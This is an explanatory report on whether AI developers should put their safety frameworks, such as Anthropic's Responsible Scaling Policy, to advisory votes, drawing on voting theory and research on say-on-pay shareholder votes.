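# Advisory votes on AI developers' safety frameworks

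## Safety frameworks, who decides on them, and what an advisory vote would add

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which capabilities of its systems it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

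Each developer writes its own safety framework, judges whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds, and can change the framework. In an advisory vote, shareholders, employees, users or a sample of the public could approve or reject the framework or a change to it, but the result would not bind the company.

All twelve documents describe deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a way of updating the text. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development. One of those eight was Anthropic's, and the company rewrote its conditions two months after METR's comparison.

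### From test to safeguard

Anthropic's handling of chemical and biological weapons follows the usual sequence of threshold, test and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at an AI system that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic tests for this with a set of evaluations before release. In September 2026 it concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached this threshold but not the next, at which a model could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. A model that reaches the first threshold requires a standing package of safeguards: classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders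 who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls.

Other thresholds leave far more to judgement. Anthropic would cross its threshold for automated research and development if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It would also cross the threshold if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This means that the company observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if "effective scale" (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. For models at this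 level, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, and published risk assessments that at least one outside party reviews.

Such a condition cannot be measured directly, and in the autumn of 2026 informed people disagreed about whether it had been met. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models that Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, as the company maintained, but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had crossed it. She was responding to the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which in early November warned investors that the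 company "may imminently meet" the condition. By 10 November an amended filing treated the condition as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that relays the American site Gizmodo. Playtech interprets the change as a new assessment of risk that does not necessarily reflect any recent technical discovery. Anyone voting on this framework would therefore be approving both a definition and the discretion of the people who apply it.

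### Who approves and changes the frameworks

At Anthropic those people are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They make the final judgement on each Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the dangers its models pose, and propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and can appoint four of its seven directors, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains.

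Outsiders take part by reviewing the Risk Reports. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review in other cases, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, the reviewers did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk. Reviewers evaluate the risk assessment but have no part in approving the policy.

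Anthropic's employees have no formal role in amending its policy, but they can report breaches of it anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to silence safety concerns. Under version 3.4, unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, out of a workforce that NPR puts at 5,300. In the previous version, Anthropic had promised these reports to everyone with regular clearance.

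The other large developers' accountability passages, which METR collected in December 2025, mostly concern decisions about particular models. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that approves the threat models behind each threshold and may consult independent experts. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, the chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also commits to having third parties test models or safeguards when it thinks a release warrants this and such testing is available.

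At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body judges a model's safety case. The company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. At Meta, a leadership team approves a model for release or asks for more testing, with advice from outside experts "where appropriate". xAI assigns each risk to a named owner inside the company and may notify law enforcement of an imminent threat. Across all five developers, outsiders test, advise or receive notice, but none of the passages gives shareholders, staff, users or the public a vote on the framework.

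### A change made without a vote

Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026 is the clearest example of a change that such a vote might have covered. Until then, the policy rested on a public commitment, restated at the start of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

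Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company declines to follow the industry recommendations alone. Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's remaining duty to pause depends on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own fall short of theirs. In exchange, the company committed to publishing the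 Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, against which it grades itself.

Version 2 of the policy already had today's amendment procedure, so the decision lay with the board, in consultation with the Trust. The rules require no notice before a change takes effect. Anthropic (2026) published the new text and a post explaining it on 24 February, the day the policy took effect, so objections could only come afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

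Readers did influence the wording after the policy took effect. Anthropic (2026) credits them in its public version log with noticing two unclear passages, which it revised on 2 April. One concerned the meaning of a doubled rate of progress. The other now says clearly that the company remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Anthropic says neither edit significantly changed the substance.

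A vote might well have endorsed the rewrite. The argument about rivals is serious, and shareholders in particular would bear much of the cost of a pause that competitors ignored. But a ballot before 24 February would have forced the company to publish the new text and its reasons while the old promise was still in force, and it would have recorded how many voters supported and opposed the change. Voting on every revision would not have been sensible, because Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and several of those made only small changes.

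### Existing duties to publish and explain

California law already requires some of this publicity. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer of frontier models to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It therefore breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but it may amend the framework and explain the change afterwards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, including how far third-party evaluators took part.

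New York's RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). In the European Union, companies may sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and log how and why they change their framework. They send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if one is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

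These laws complicate the question of what people would vote on. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles statutory requirements in separate compliance documents. The policy is better known and has more ambitious aims, but the company's legal duty to keep its word might apply to a different document. Voters would therefore need to know which document they were voting on.

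The existing commitment closest to an advisory vote is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework and to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and their adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves nobody can meet this commitment by saying so. A company that held an advisory vote could give an unusually concrete account of how it involves others.

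An earlier set of pledges suggests that AI companies only partly keep voluntary commitments when nobody checks them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from promises the US government first secured in 2023. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only public evidence up to the end of 2024, so a company could score low because it had not acted or because it had not disclosed what it did. Outsiders cannot tell which, so Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges include disclosures the public can verify.

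### What counts as an advisory vote

An advisory vote is a vote whose result the company may lawfully ignore. Otherwise it works like any other vote, with a defined electorate, a fixed question, and a count of those for and against. Companies and campaigners also use several similar mechanisms, which differ in who takes part and what the company must do with the result.

| Device | Who takes part | What it produces | Effect on the company |
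|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote | A defined electorate | A count for and against a set text | None in law; the company decides |
| Binding vote | A defined electorate | A count for and against a set text | The result settles the matter |
| Consultation | Anyone the company invites, or anyone who writes in | Comments and reasons, usually without a count | The company chooses what to use |
| Opinion poll | A sample that the pollster selects | An estimate of what a population thinks | None; anyone can commission one |
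| Petition | People who already agree | A number of signatures, with no count of opponents | None, unless a rule attaches one |

Anthropic's corporate governance rules include a binding vote. NPR reports that dissolving the Long-Term Benefit Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. The April 2026 edits resemble the outcome of a consultation, in that readers commented and the company chose two points to fix. Nobody knows how many other readers wanted the old promise restored.

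An advisory vote most resembles an opinion poll when the voters are a sample of the public. A pollster asks people about their attitudes, often people who have never heard of the safety framework, and the company is not involved. It becomes an advisory vote when the company asks the sample to approve or reject a particular text and accepts beforehand that the result will count as that group's verdict.

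No AI developer is known to have put its safety framework to an advisory vote of any of these groups, and there appears to be no detailed published scheme for holding one.

How much an advisory vote could add depends partly on what voters can see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to private data. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Shareholders or members of the public, with only the published version, would be poorly placed to judge whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. They could still judge whether the threshold makes sense, whether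 the safeguards are proportionate to it, and whether the company has given a good reason for changing either. An advisory vote is therefore better suited to the text of a framework, especially a major revision, than to the release of a model.

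## How a vote without legal force can change a decision

An advisory vote can change a board's decision by informing directors or by putting pressure on them. If voters know something that the directors do not, the result gives the directors a reason to reconsider. The result may also make it riskier for directors to carry on as before, because shareholders who have just learned how many others share their discontent may vote them out, or because employees, regulators and journalists may act on it. This pressure can change a decision even if the voters are wrong, but the result is useful as information only if they judge well and vote according to their judgment.

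### What a board can learn from the count

The argument that votes provide information goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet made a statistical case for democracy. As *Aggregating Information by Voting* recounts, he argued that if many people judge a question independently, and each is right more often than wrong, the majority is very likely to be right.

Suppose a board thinks there is a 30% chance that its safety framework is inadequate, and asks 25 investors to vote on it. Each investor judges correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. Fifteen vote against the framework and ten vote in favour.

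The directors' initial 30% probability that the framework is inadequate corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. An investor votes against the framework with probability 60% if it is inadequate, and with probability 40%, by mistake, if it is adequate. Each vote against therefore multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and each vote in favour divides them by 1.5. Ten votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining five votes against multiply the odds by 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. The new odds are about 3.25 to 1, a probability of about 76%. The directors, who initially thought the framework was probably adequate, should now think it is probably inadequate, even though each investor judges correctly only 60% of the time.

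The margin matters as well as which side wins. A 13–12 vote against would have raised the probability only to 39%, while a 20–5 vote would have raised it above 99%. Directors who look only at whether the framework passed would treat these two results the same. In the election model in *Voting as communicating* (McMurray 2016), politicians respond to the margin of victory, and a large one gives the winner a mandate for bolder changes.

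The calculation depends heavily on the investors' independence. Many institutional investors take recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that tell them how to vote. Suppose that ten of the fifteen opponents copied one adviser, who is no more accurate than they are. Their ten votes then count as one judgement, leaving the board with six independent judgements against the framework and ten in favour. The odds that the framework is inadequate fall by a factor of 1.5 to the fourth power, which takes the probability from the board's original 30% to about 8%. The 15–10 vote against the framework is therefore evidence that it is adequate. The adviser would have to be right about 88% of the time just for the vote to leave the probability at 30%.

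A proxy adviser may also have commercial reasons to make its recommendations less informative than they could be. In the model in *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, 2026), an adviser maximizes its profit by providing informative, unbiased research reports but making recommendations that are only partly informative and are biased against whichever option seemed more likely beforehand. These recommendations produce close votes, which make the adviser's advice more valuable.

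Committed opponents also make the result harder to interpret. If five of the fifteen would have voted against any framework, the remaining votes split 10–10 and the board should stay at 30%. A board that sees only the total cannot tell whether 76%, 30% or 8% is right, and directors who dislike the result can pick the explanation that suits them. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, describe politicians explaining away protests by claiming that the protesters are paid or have ulterior motives.

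### Why voters may not vote as they judge

The reasoning so far assumes that the investors vote honestly. Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, modeled whether shareholders would do so if they knew that management would see the count and then decide whether to carry out the proposal. They found that when the interests of shareholders and management are not closely aligned, the vote generally fails to convey what shareholders think. In their summary, *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (2010), they write that a binding vote always conveys some of this information.

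The reason is easiest to see in a closely related model of petitions and protests. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini 2017) introduced the model, and Ekmekci and Lauermann extended it. Each participant has a private, imperfect indication of which of two policies is right. The decision-maker looks at how many take part and acts if this evidence is strong enough. Everyone would agree on the policy if they knew the facts, and they differ only in how much doubt they will accept.

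In the example, suppose that the investors want a revision if the framework is more likely than not to be inadequate. A revision would cost the board money and cause delay, so the board wants to be 80% sure that the framework is inadequate before revising it. A 15–10 vote against the framework would make the board only 76% sure, so it will revise the framework only if at least 16 investors vote against it.

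An investor who thinks the framework is adequate can change the outcome only if the other 24 have split 15–9 against it. If they voted honestly, that split implies an 83% probability that the framework is inadequate, and her own contrary opinion lowers this only to 76%. She therefore wants a revision in the one situation where her vote matters, so she votes against the framework even though she considers it adequate. Every other investor can reason in the same way, and the result is 25–0 against the framework whether it is good or bad. In this outcome, which economists call babbling, the directors understand why the vote was unanimous, so they learn nothing from it and still put the probability that the framework is inadequate at 30%.

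The more the voters know, the more reluctant a board can be before an informative vote becomes impossible. The investor starts from the odds at which the board would act, removes her own vote against the framework, and then allows for her contrary opinion. Each step divides the odds by 1.5. If the board insists on odds above 2.25 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5), or about 69% certainty, she will still favour a revision, so no informative vote is possible. If each investor were right 75% of the time, each step would divide the odds by 3 and the limit would rise to 90%. This is one reason why discussion before a vote can help, even though copying an adviser does harm. In *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini model protests and predict that sharing information within social groups can make the collective signal more informative.

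There is evidence that investors vote strategically, though not all real investors calculate like this and real advisory votes are rarely unanimous. In a working paper of November 2025, Barry, Pinnington and Zhao estimated a model on the voting records of large US mutual funds and found that large shareholders' support for proposals can differ considerably from what their preferences imply. Shareholders who can also trade have another reason to mislead. In the model in *Voting and Trading*, a shareholder whose vote will not be decisive gains by voting for the worse option and then trading on her private information. A developer may therefore be mistaken to read a vote on its framework as 25 sincere opinions, even if no voter copied another.

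A board can fix some of this by promising in advance how it will use the result. Suppose it promises to revise the framework if at least 14 of the 25 investors vote against. An investor's vote then matters only if exactly 13 of the other 24 vote against. In that case, an investor who thinks the framework is adequate puts the probability of inadequacy at 39% and votes in favour, while an investor who thinks it inadequate puts the probability at 59% and votes against, so honest voting is in everyone's interest. Ekmekci and Lauermann note that with a large electorate both the decision-maker and the voters would be better off under a fixed rule, which makes the freedom to ignore the result a disadvantage for a board that wants good advice.

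Such a promise comes close to making the vote binding, but a board could limit it to one part of the decision. Heese's *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making* compares procedures in which a vote narrows the options and the decision-maker chooses among the rest. The procedures that best protect the decision-maker against bad outcomes let voters authorise or block one extreme option and leave the decision-maker free to choose among the others. For a safety framework, the company might promise not to remove a commitment to pause against a majority's wishes, but treat the vote as advice on everything else.

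The effort of voting can also make votes more credible. An investor who thinks the framework is inadequate will go to more trouble to oppose it than one who is just going along with the opposition, so turnout gives some indication of how many investors think it inadequate. A later version of *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) finds that votes can convey information when voting takes effort, even where effortless voting would convey none. If people can vote for either option and the decision-maker strongly favours one, only supporters of the other have reason to vote. A board that is reluctant to revise its framework should then pay more attention to the number of votes against it than to the percentage.

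US mutual funds must vote their shares, but hedge funds, activist investors and managers of private wealth can choose whether to vote. Iliev and Lowry (2026), in *Optional Shareholder Voting*, find that only 44% of these institutional managers vote on executive pay. Investors might not vote because they are content, uninformed or indifferent, so a board can learn from low turnout only if it has some idea why they didn't vote.

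### The cost of ignoring a result

An advisory vote puts pressure on directors once the result is public. Before the vote, a shareholder who dislikes a framework may not know whether anyone else does. Afterwards everyone, including the directors, knows how many do, so opponents can act together more easily. The directors then weigh the drawbacks of changing course against those of standing firm. *Low-Cost Shareholder Activism* (2012), a review of research on shareholder proposals, describes activists who build broad support for a symbolic vote on the assumption that boards will respond because "symbols have consequences", such as damage to their reputation.

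After a vote against an AI developer's safety framework, shareholders might vote against the directors responsible for it or support rival candidates. Researchers who lost confidence in the company might leave for a competitor. Investors might sell their shares if they took the result as a sign of future accidents or lawsuits, and a regulator or journalist might use it as a reason to look more closely at the company's safety work. Directors face little risk of losing their seats, however, where a controlling shareholder can outvote everyone else. Most of the evidence on how often boards give way comes from votes on executive pay and climate plans.

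Pressure can make a board act on a vote that would not persuade it through information alone. Suppose that revising the framework would cost the company 8 units of money and that keeping an inadequate one would cost it 10. The board will revise only if it is at least 80% sure that the framework is inadequate, since 80% of 10 is 8. Now suppose that ignoring 14 or more votes against the framework would cost another 3 through campaigns against directors and lost staff. After such a vote, the board will revise if it is at least 50% sure, since 50% of 10 is 5 and the extra 3 brings the total to 8. If investors vote honestly, 14 votes against imply a 59% probability that the framework is inadequate, so the board revises at 14. This is the same rule as in the earlier promise, and it gives investors the same reason to vote honestly.

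Levit and Malenko studied one source of pressure, an activist investor who can start a proxy fight, which is a campaign to replace directors. They found, surprisingly, that the activist makes the vote more informative only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with those of the other shareholders.

A possible explanation follows from the numbers above. A proxy fight is expensive, so an activist who shares the other shareholders' views will start one only when the evidence is considerably stronger than they would need to favour a revision, and voters still have to exaggerate to get one. An activist who is much keener on change will act on weaker evidence, so exaggeration becomes risky because it could bring about a revision that the voters do not want. At an AI developer, an investor with unusually strict views on safety could therefore make other shareholders' votes more truthful,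 even if most of them thought those views excessive. Levit and Malenko also find that in some cases a non-binding vote conveys shareholders' expectations better than a binding one.

A drawback of pressure is that it can work even when the voters are wrong. Shareholders could use it to demand weaker safeguards because the present ones delay products. Directors also still decide the details, and they may agree to a demand but make changes that have little effect.

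*Managerial Response to Shareholder Empowerment* (Cuñat, Lü and Wu, 2021) found this kind of partial concession in a dispute over how US companies elect directors. Under the traditional plurality rule, a candidate without an opponent could win with a single vote. Shareholders proposed a majority standard, which requires a director to get more votes for than against, but their proposals were advisory, and managers rarely carried them out even when they passed. From 2006, Delaware and other states changed the law so that boards could not undo a majority standard that shareholders had written into a company's bylaws.

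Cuñat and colleagues compared companies in states that had changed the law with companies in states that had not yet changed it. Managers in the first group began to act before shareholders did, and they put forward up to 24.2% more proposals of their own for majority voting. But they often introduced the standard through internal guidelines or the corporate charter, where shareholders had less control. They also added policies that let the board decide whether to accept a defeated director's resignation. Managers resisted most at companies where the stock market's reaction suggested that the change would do shareholders the least good or the most harm, so some of the resistance may have served shareholders.

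A developer could respond to a hostile vote in the same way. If voters rejected a weaker commitment to pause, the company might restore the word "pause" but let itself decide whether the conditions for a pause had been met. To find out whether the vote had worked, readers would have to compare the versions of the framework.

### Voters who know less than the developer

The most serious objection to an advisory vote on a safety framework is that the developer knows far more than the voters. If each of the 25 investors were right only 52% of the time, the 15–10 vote would raise the board's probability from 30% to 39%, which would seldom justify a revision. If they were right less than half the time, perhaps because the company's publicity had misled them, votes against the framework would be evidence in its favour.

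A large number of voters can make up for how little each one knows, as Condorcet saw. If 1,000 people were each right 52% of the time and voted 520–480 against, the probability would rise from 30% to about 91%. But this again requires their errors to be independent, and people who vote on a safety framework will mostly rely on the same source, the developer's publications. If the developer withholds the most informative evidence, as Anthropic largely did with METR's October 2026 assessment, all 1,000 voters may make the same mistake, and their votes together may provide little more evidence than a single vote.

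It would help if people who know little abstained. In the model in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, people become more willing to vote as their own information improves and less willing as other people's improves. The resulting turnout is the best possible, even though the information of those who abstain goes unused. This assumes that voters can tell how much they know, which many probably cannot on a subject like the automation of AI research, where well-informed people disagree about what has already happened.

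Even perfectly informed shareholders might approve a framework that is bad for everyone else. If a model helped someone to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would own no shares in the developer and would have had no vote. Shareholders would lose money, but their losses could be far smaller than the harm. Fund managers' attitudes to environmental damage suggest that many would ignore this wider harm when they vote. *Making sure your vote does not count* (2024), a study of green shareholder activism, reports that 82% of managers feel no ethical obligation to take environmental side effects into account when voting. The true figure is probably higher, according to the study, because people tend to give the answer that makes them look good. A shareholder vote may therefore show whether a framework is good for the company, but not whether it is safe enough for the public.

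However, technical knowledge cannot settle every choice in a safety framework. Anthropic's engineers are better placed than its shareholders or users to estimate whether a classifier will stop a determined attacker. But the engineers have no special authority on how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable in exchange for faster progress, or on whether a careful developer should pause while its competitors carry on. People who vote on such questions report what they want. There is no correct answer, so the 60% accuracy in the example has no equivalent. A board can learn what voters want even if those voters could not explain how any of the safeguards work.

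A vote can also show whether people trust the developer. Directors may know that they intend to keep a commitment, but their own experts cannot tell them whether employees, customers or the public believe them. Voters can judge this from what they can observe, such as whether the company has kept earlier promises and explained its reasons before changing them. If voters reject a technically sound framework because they do not believe the company will follow it, the remedy may be an outside check on compliance rather than a different threshold.

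This reply justifies less than a claim to collective wisdom would. A vote on values shows only the voters' values, so a poll of shareholders cannot stand in for the views of the public. Some voters will also reject a framework only because they have misunderstood it. The count doesn't show why people voted as they did. Fifteen votes against a framework could come from eight investors who think the safeguards are too weak and seven who think they are too expensive, and the directors could not tell from the total which way to revise it.

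## What advisory votes on executive pay have changed

Say on pay, an advisory shareholder vote on executive pay, is the advisory vote whose effects have been measured best. Listed companies have held these votes in Britain since 2003 and in the United States since 2011, so researchers can compare thousands of results with what boards did next.

Britain introduced the vote to stop "rewards for failure", such as large payoffs for chief executives who had done badly. Regulations issued in 2002 required listed companies to report on directors' pay and put the report to an advisory vote at each annual meeting. Such votes were new to UK company law, according to *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri and Maber, 2009). In May 2003, 50.7% of the votes at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline went against the pay report. Shareholders objected in particular to a severance deal for the chief executive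 worth an estimated £22 million. Although the vote was not binding, the board cut the severance terms from two years' pay to one, tightened the conditions on share awards and began regular consultations with shareholders.

In 2006, activists led by a union pension fund began asking American companies to adopt the vote. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, made it compulsory for listed companies starting in 2011. As Barry (2024) points out in *How Much Impact Does Say-on-Pay Have on Executive Compensation?*, American shareholders vote on what the company paid its executives the previous year, not on a plan for the next one. An AI developer could instead hold its vote before a new safety framework took effect.

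### High support and few defeats

Shareholders nearly always approve executive pay. Average support in 2026 was 92% across the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Only nine proposals had failed by 8 June, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *U.S. Proxy Season* (2026). Maister and Sparling's *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* counts five defeats among the large companies of the S&P 500, all involving an outsized grant of shares. Two of the companies that lost had also lost in 2025, so a majority vote against a pay package does not guarantee changes that satisfy shareholders.

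Companies start to worry well before they lose a pay vote. Barry puts the accepted threshold for failure at 70% support, because below that level the largest proxy adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), expects the board to act. Nearly three quarters of S&P 500 companies received at least 90% support in 2026. By the standards of pay votes, 80% support for a developer's safety framework would be a poor result, though the developer might call it a strong endorsement.

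High support could mean that shareholders are content with executive pay, or that boards remove unpopular terms before the vote. The British evidence suggests that some boards do the latter.

### What changed in British contracts

Ferri and Maber examined the 30 companies that met the most opposition in the first round of votes. Twelve of them had promised their chief executive more than a year's notice, usually two years, which set the size of the payoff on dismissal. Ten of the twelve cut the notice period to one year. Another common complaint was "retesting", which gives executives extra years to meet a performance target they have missed. Of twelve companies that allowed it, four abolished it and two shortened it. Several also set up formal consultations with their main shareholders.

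Shareholders responded with less dissent. At the 65 companies where more than 20% had voted against or abstained in 2003, the average share doing so fell from 30.6% to 11.6% a year later.

Advisory votes have changed pay contracts even at companies where few shareholders dissented. Ferri (2012), in *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation*, describes a comparison of companies with more than 20% dissent and otherwise similar companies with less than 5%. The high-dissent companies tended to remove disputed pay terms after the vote, while the low-dissent companies tended to remove them before it. To find such an effect at an AI developer, researchers would need drafts of its framework from before the vote was announced, as well as the final text.

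Ferri and Maber also studied chief executives' pay at about 600 companies between 2000 and 2005. After allowing for company size, performance and other influences, they found no change in the level of pay or in how fast it grew. But pay became more sensitive to poor performance, especially at companies where many shareholders had objected or where pay had been higher than these factors would predict. They found no similar increase at 75 junior-market companies that did not have to hold the vote, though the comparison is imperfect because these companies were much smaller.

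Investors seem to have wanted this combination. Ferri and Maber quote an official of the Association of British Insurers, who said that shareholders did not know enough to declare an executive worth £600,000 rather than £800,000, but felt more confident about the rules for setting pay. Voters on a safety framework might likewise have little to say about the exact level of a capability threshold, but have firm views on whether the company should be able to lower it without notice.

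The vote may not be the only cause of these changes. The British government was considering action on severance payments at the same time, and companies may have shortened notice periods to avoid a stricter law. The 2002 regulations also required companies to disclose more about pay. In a 2004 survey of institutional investors that Ferri and Maber cite, 70% gave the vote the highest rating for impact, while 30% gave that rating to the disclosures. Investors may overrate the vote because it is their own power, but the comparison matters for AI developers because they must already publish their frameworks under California law and do not have to hold a vote.

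*Shareholder Voting and Directors' Remuneration Report Legislation*, however, finds little evidence that strong opposition in Britain led to lower pay for chief executives or to a larger share of pay in equity. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A shorter notice period does not appear in annual pay figures unless the executive leaves, so a study of those figures can miss a change that Ferri and Maber found by reading the contracts.

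In 2013, Britain added a binding vote on future pay policy to its existing advisory vote. *Is say on pay working?*, which covers large British companies from 2009 to 2017, finds that boards facing high dissent changed their practices and that pay followed performance more closely after the reform. Because both votes were then in force, these later results cannot show what an advisory vote achieves alone.

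### Whether pay fell

The best evidence that say-on-pay laws affect how much executives are paid comes from a comparison across countries. Correa and Lel's *Say on Pay Laws, Executive Compensation, CEO Pay Slice, and Firm Value* covers more than 17,000 companies in 38 countries from 2000 to 2012, when eleven countries passed such laws. After a law passed, chief executives' pay was about 7% lower than at companies not subject to one, and 5% more sensitive to performance. At companies that had previously paid more than expected, pay fell by 18.5%.

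These are relative declines, so pay may still have risen. If pay rose from 100 to 120 in countries without such laws, a 7% relative decline would mean it rose from 100 to about 112 in countries with them. Countries that passed these laws may have introduced other corporate reforms at the same time, and a comparison between countries cannot fully separate their effects. In an earlier version of the study, Correa and Lel (2013) report that advisory laws influenced several aspects of pay policy, while mandatory laws affected only the growth of pay.

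Pay went up at small American companies. US regulators exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the vote for its first two years. In the first year, chief executives' pay rose 23% more at companies just above this line than at those just below it, as companies above the line replaced fixed pay with pay tied to performance. Executives may have demanded more money because performance pay is riskier.

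In *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance*, Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2016) used close results to isolate the effect of adopting say on pay. Between 2006 and 2010, shareholders at many US companies voted on whether to ask for an advisory vote on executive pay. A company where 51% voted in favour probably differs little from one where 49% did, but a narrow win raised the chance of adoption by 40 to 50 percentage points. On the day of the result, shares in companies where the proposal narrowly passed gained 1.8% to 2.7% relative to those where it narrowly failed. Dividing this gain by the added chance of adoption suggests that adopting say on pay raises a company's value by about 5%.

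Yet the level and structure of pay at these companies did not change systematically, nor did the chance that the chief executive would leave. Profitability improved, and Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe conclude that shareholders use say on pay as a regular vote of confidence in the chief executive. If so, shareholders could also use a vote on a safety framework to judge the company's management, and might approve a weak framework because they support the chief executive.

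Advisory votes had not made high pay rare by 2026. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* reports that average support for pay plans reached its highest level in three seasons while median pay for S&P 500 chief executives reached a record of about $17.5 million. Pay might have risen faster without the vote, but shareholders who approve a pay plan are evidently not asking for restraint. An advisory vote on a safety framework could similarly improve the conditions for a pause without slowing AI development.

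### Proxy advisers and the 30% line

Studies of American votes show how much the pressure on boards depends on proxy advisers. In *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch analysed the reports that ISS and its main competitor, Glass Lewis, wrote on 1,275 large US companies in 2011. ISS rated each pay plan on five aspects, including severance, disclosure and the match between pay and performance, and recommended voting against 11.3% of the plans. An ISS recommendation against a plan was associated with 24.7 percentage points more shareholder opposition, and one from Glass Lewis with 12.9 points more.

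Shareholders might have disliked the pay plans that ISS opposed even without its recommendation. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen (2016) tested this by comparing similar companies just on either side of a cutoff in ISS's guidelines, which gave them different chances of a negative recommendation. They estimate that a negative recommendation itself reduced support by about 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011. The gap in support between plans that ISS supported and plans that it opposed has narrowed only a little since then. In 2026, according to Cooley, average support was 94.4% for plans that ISS supported and 73.5% for plans that it opposed.

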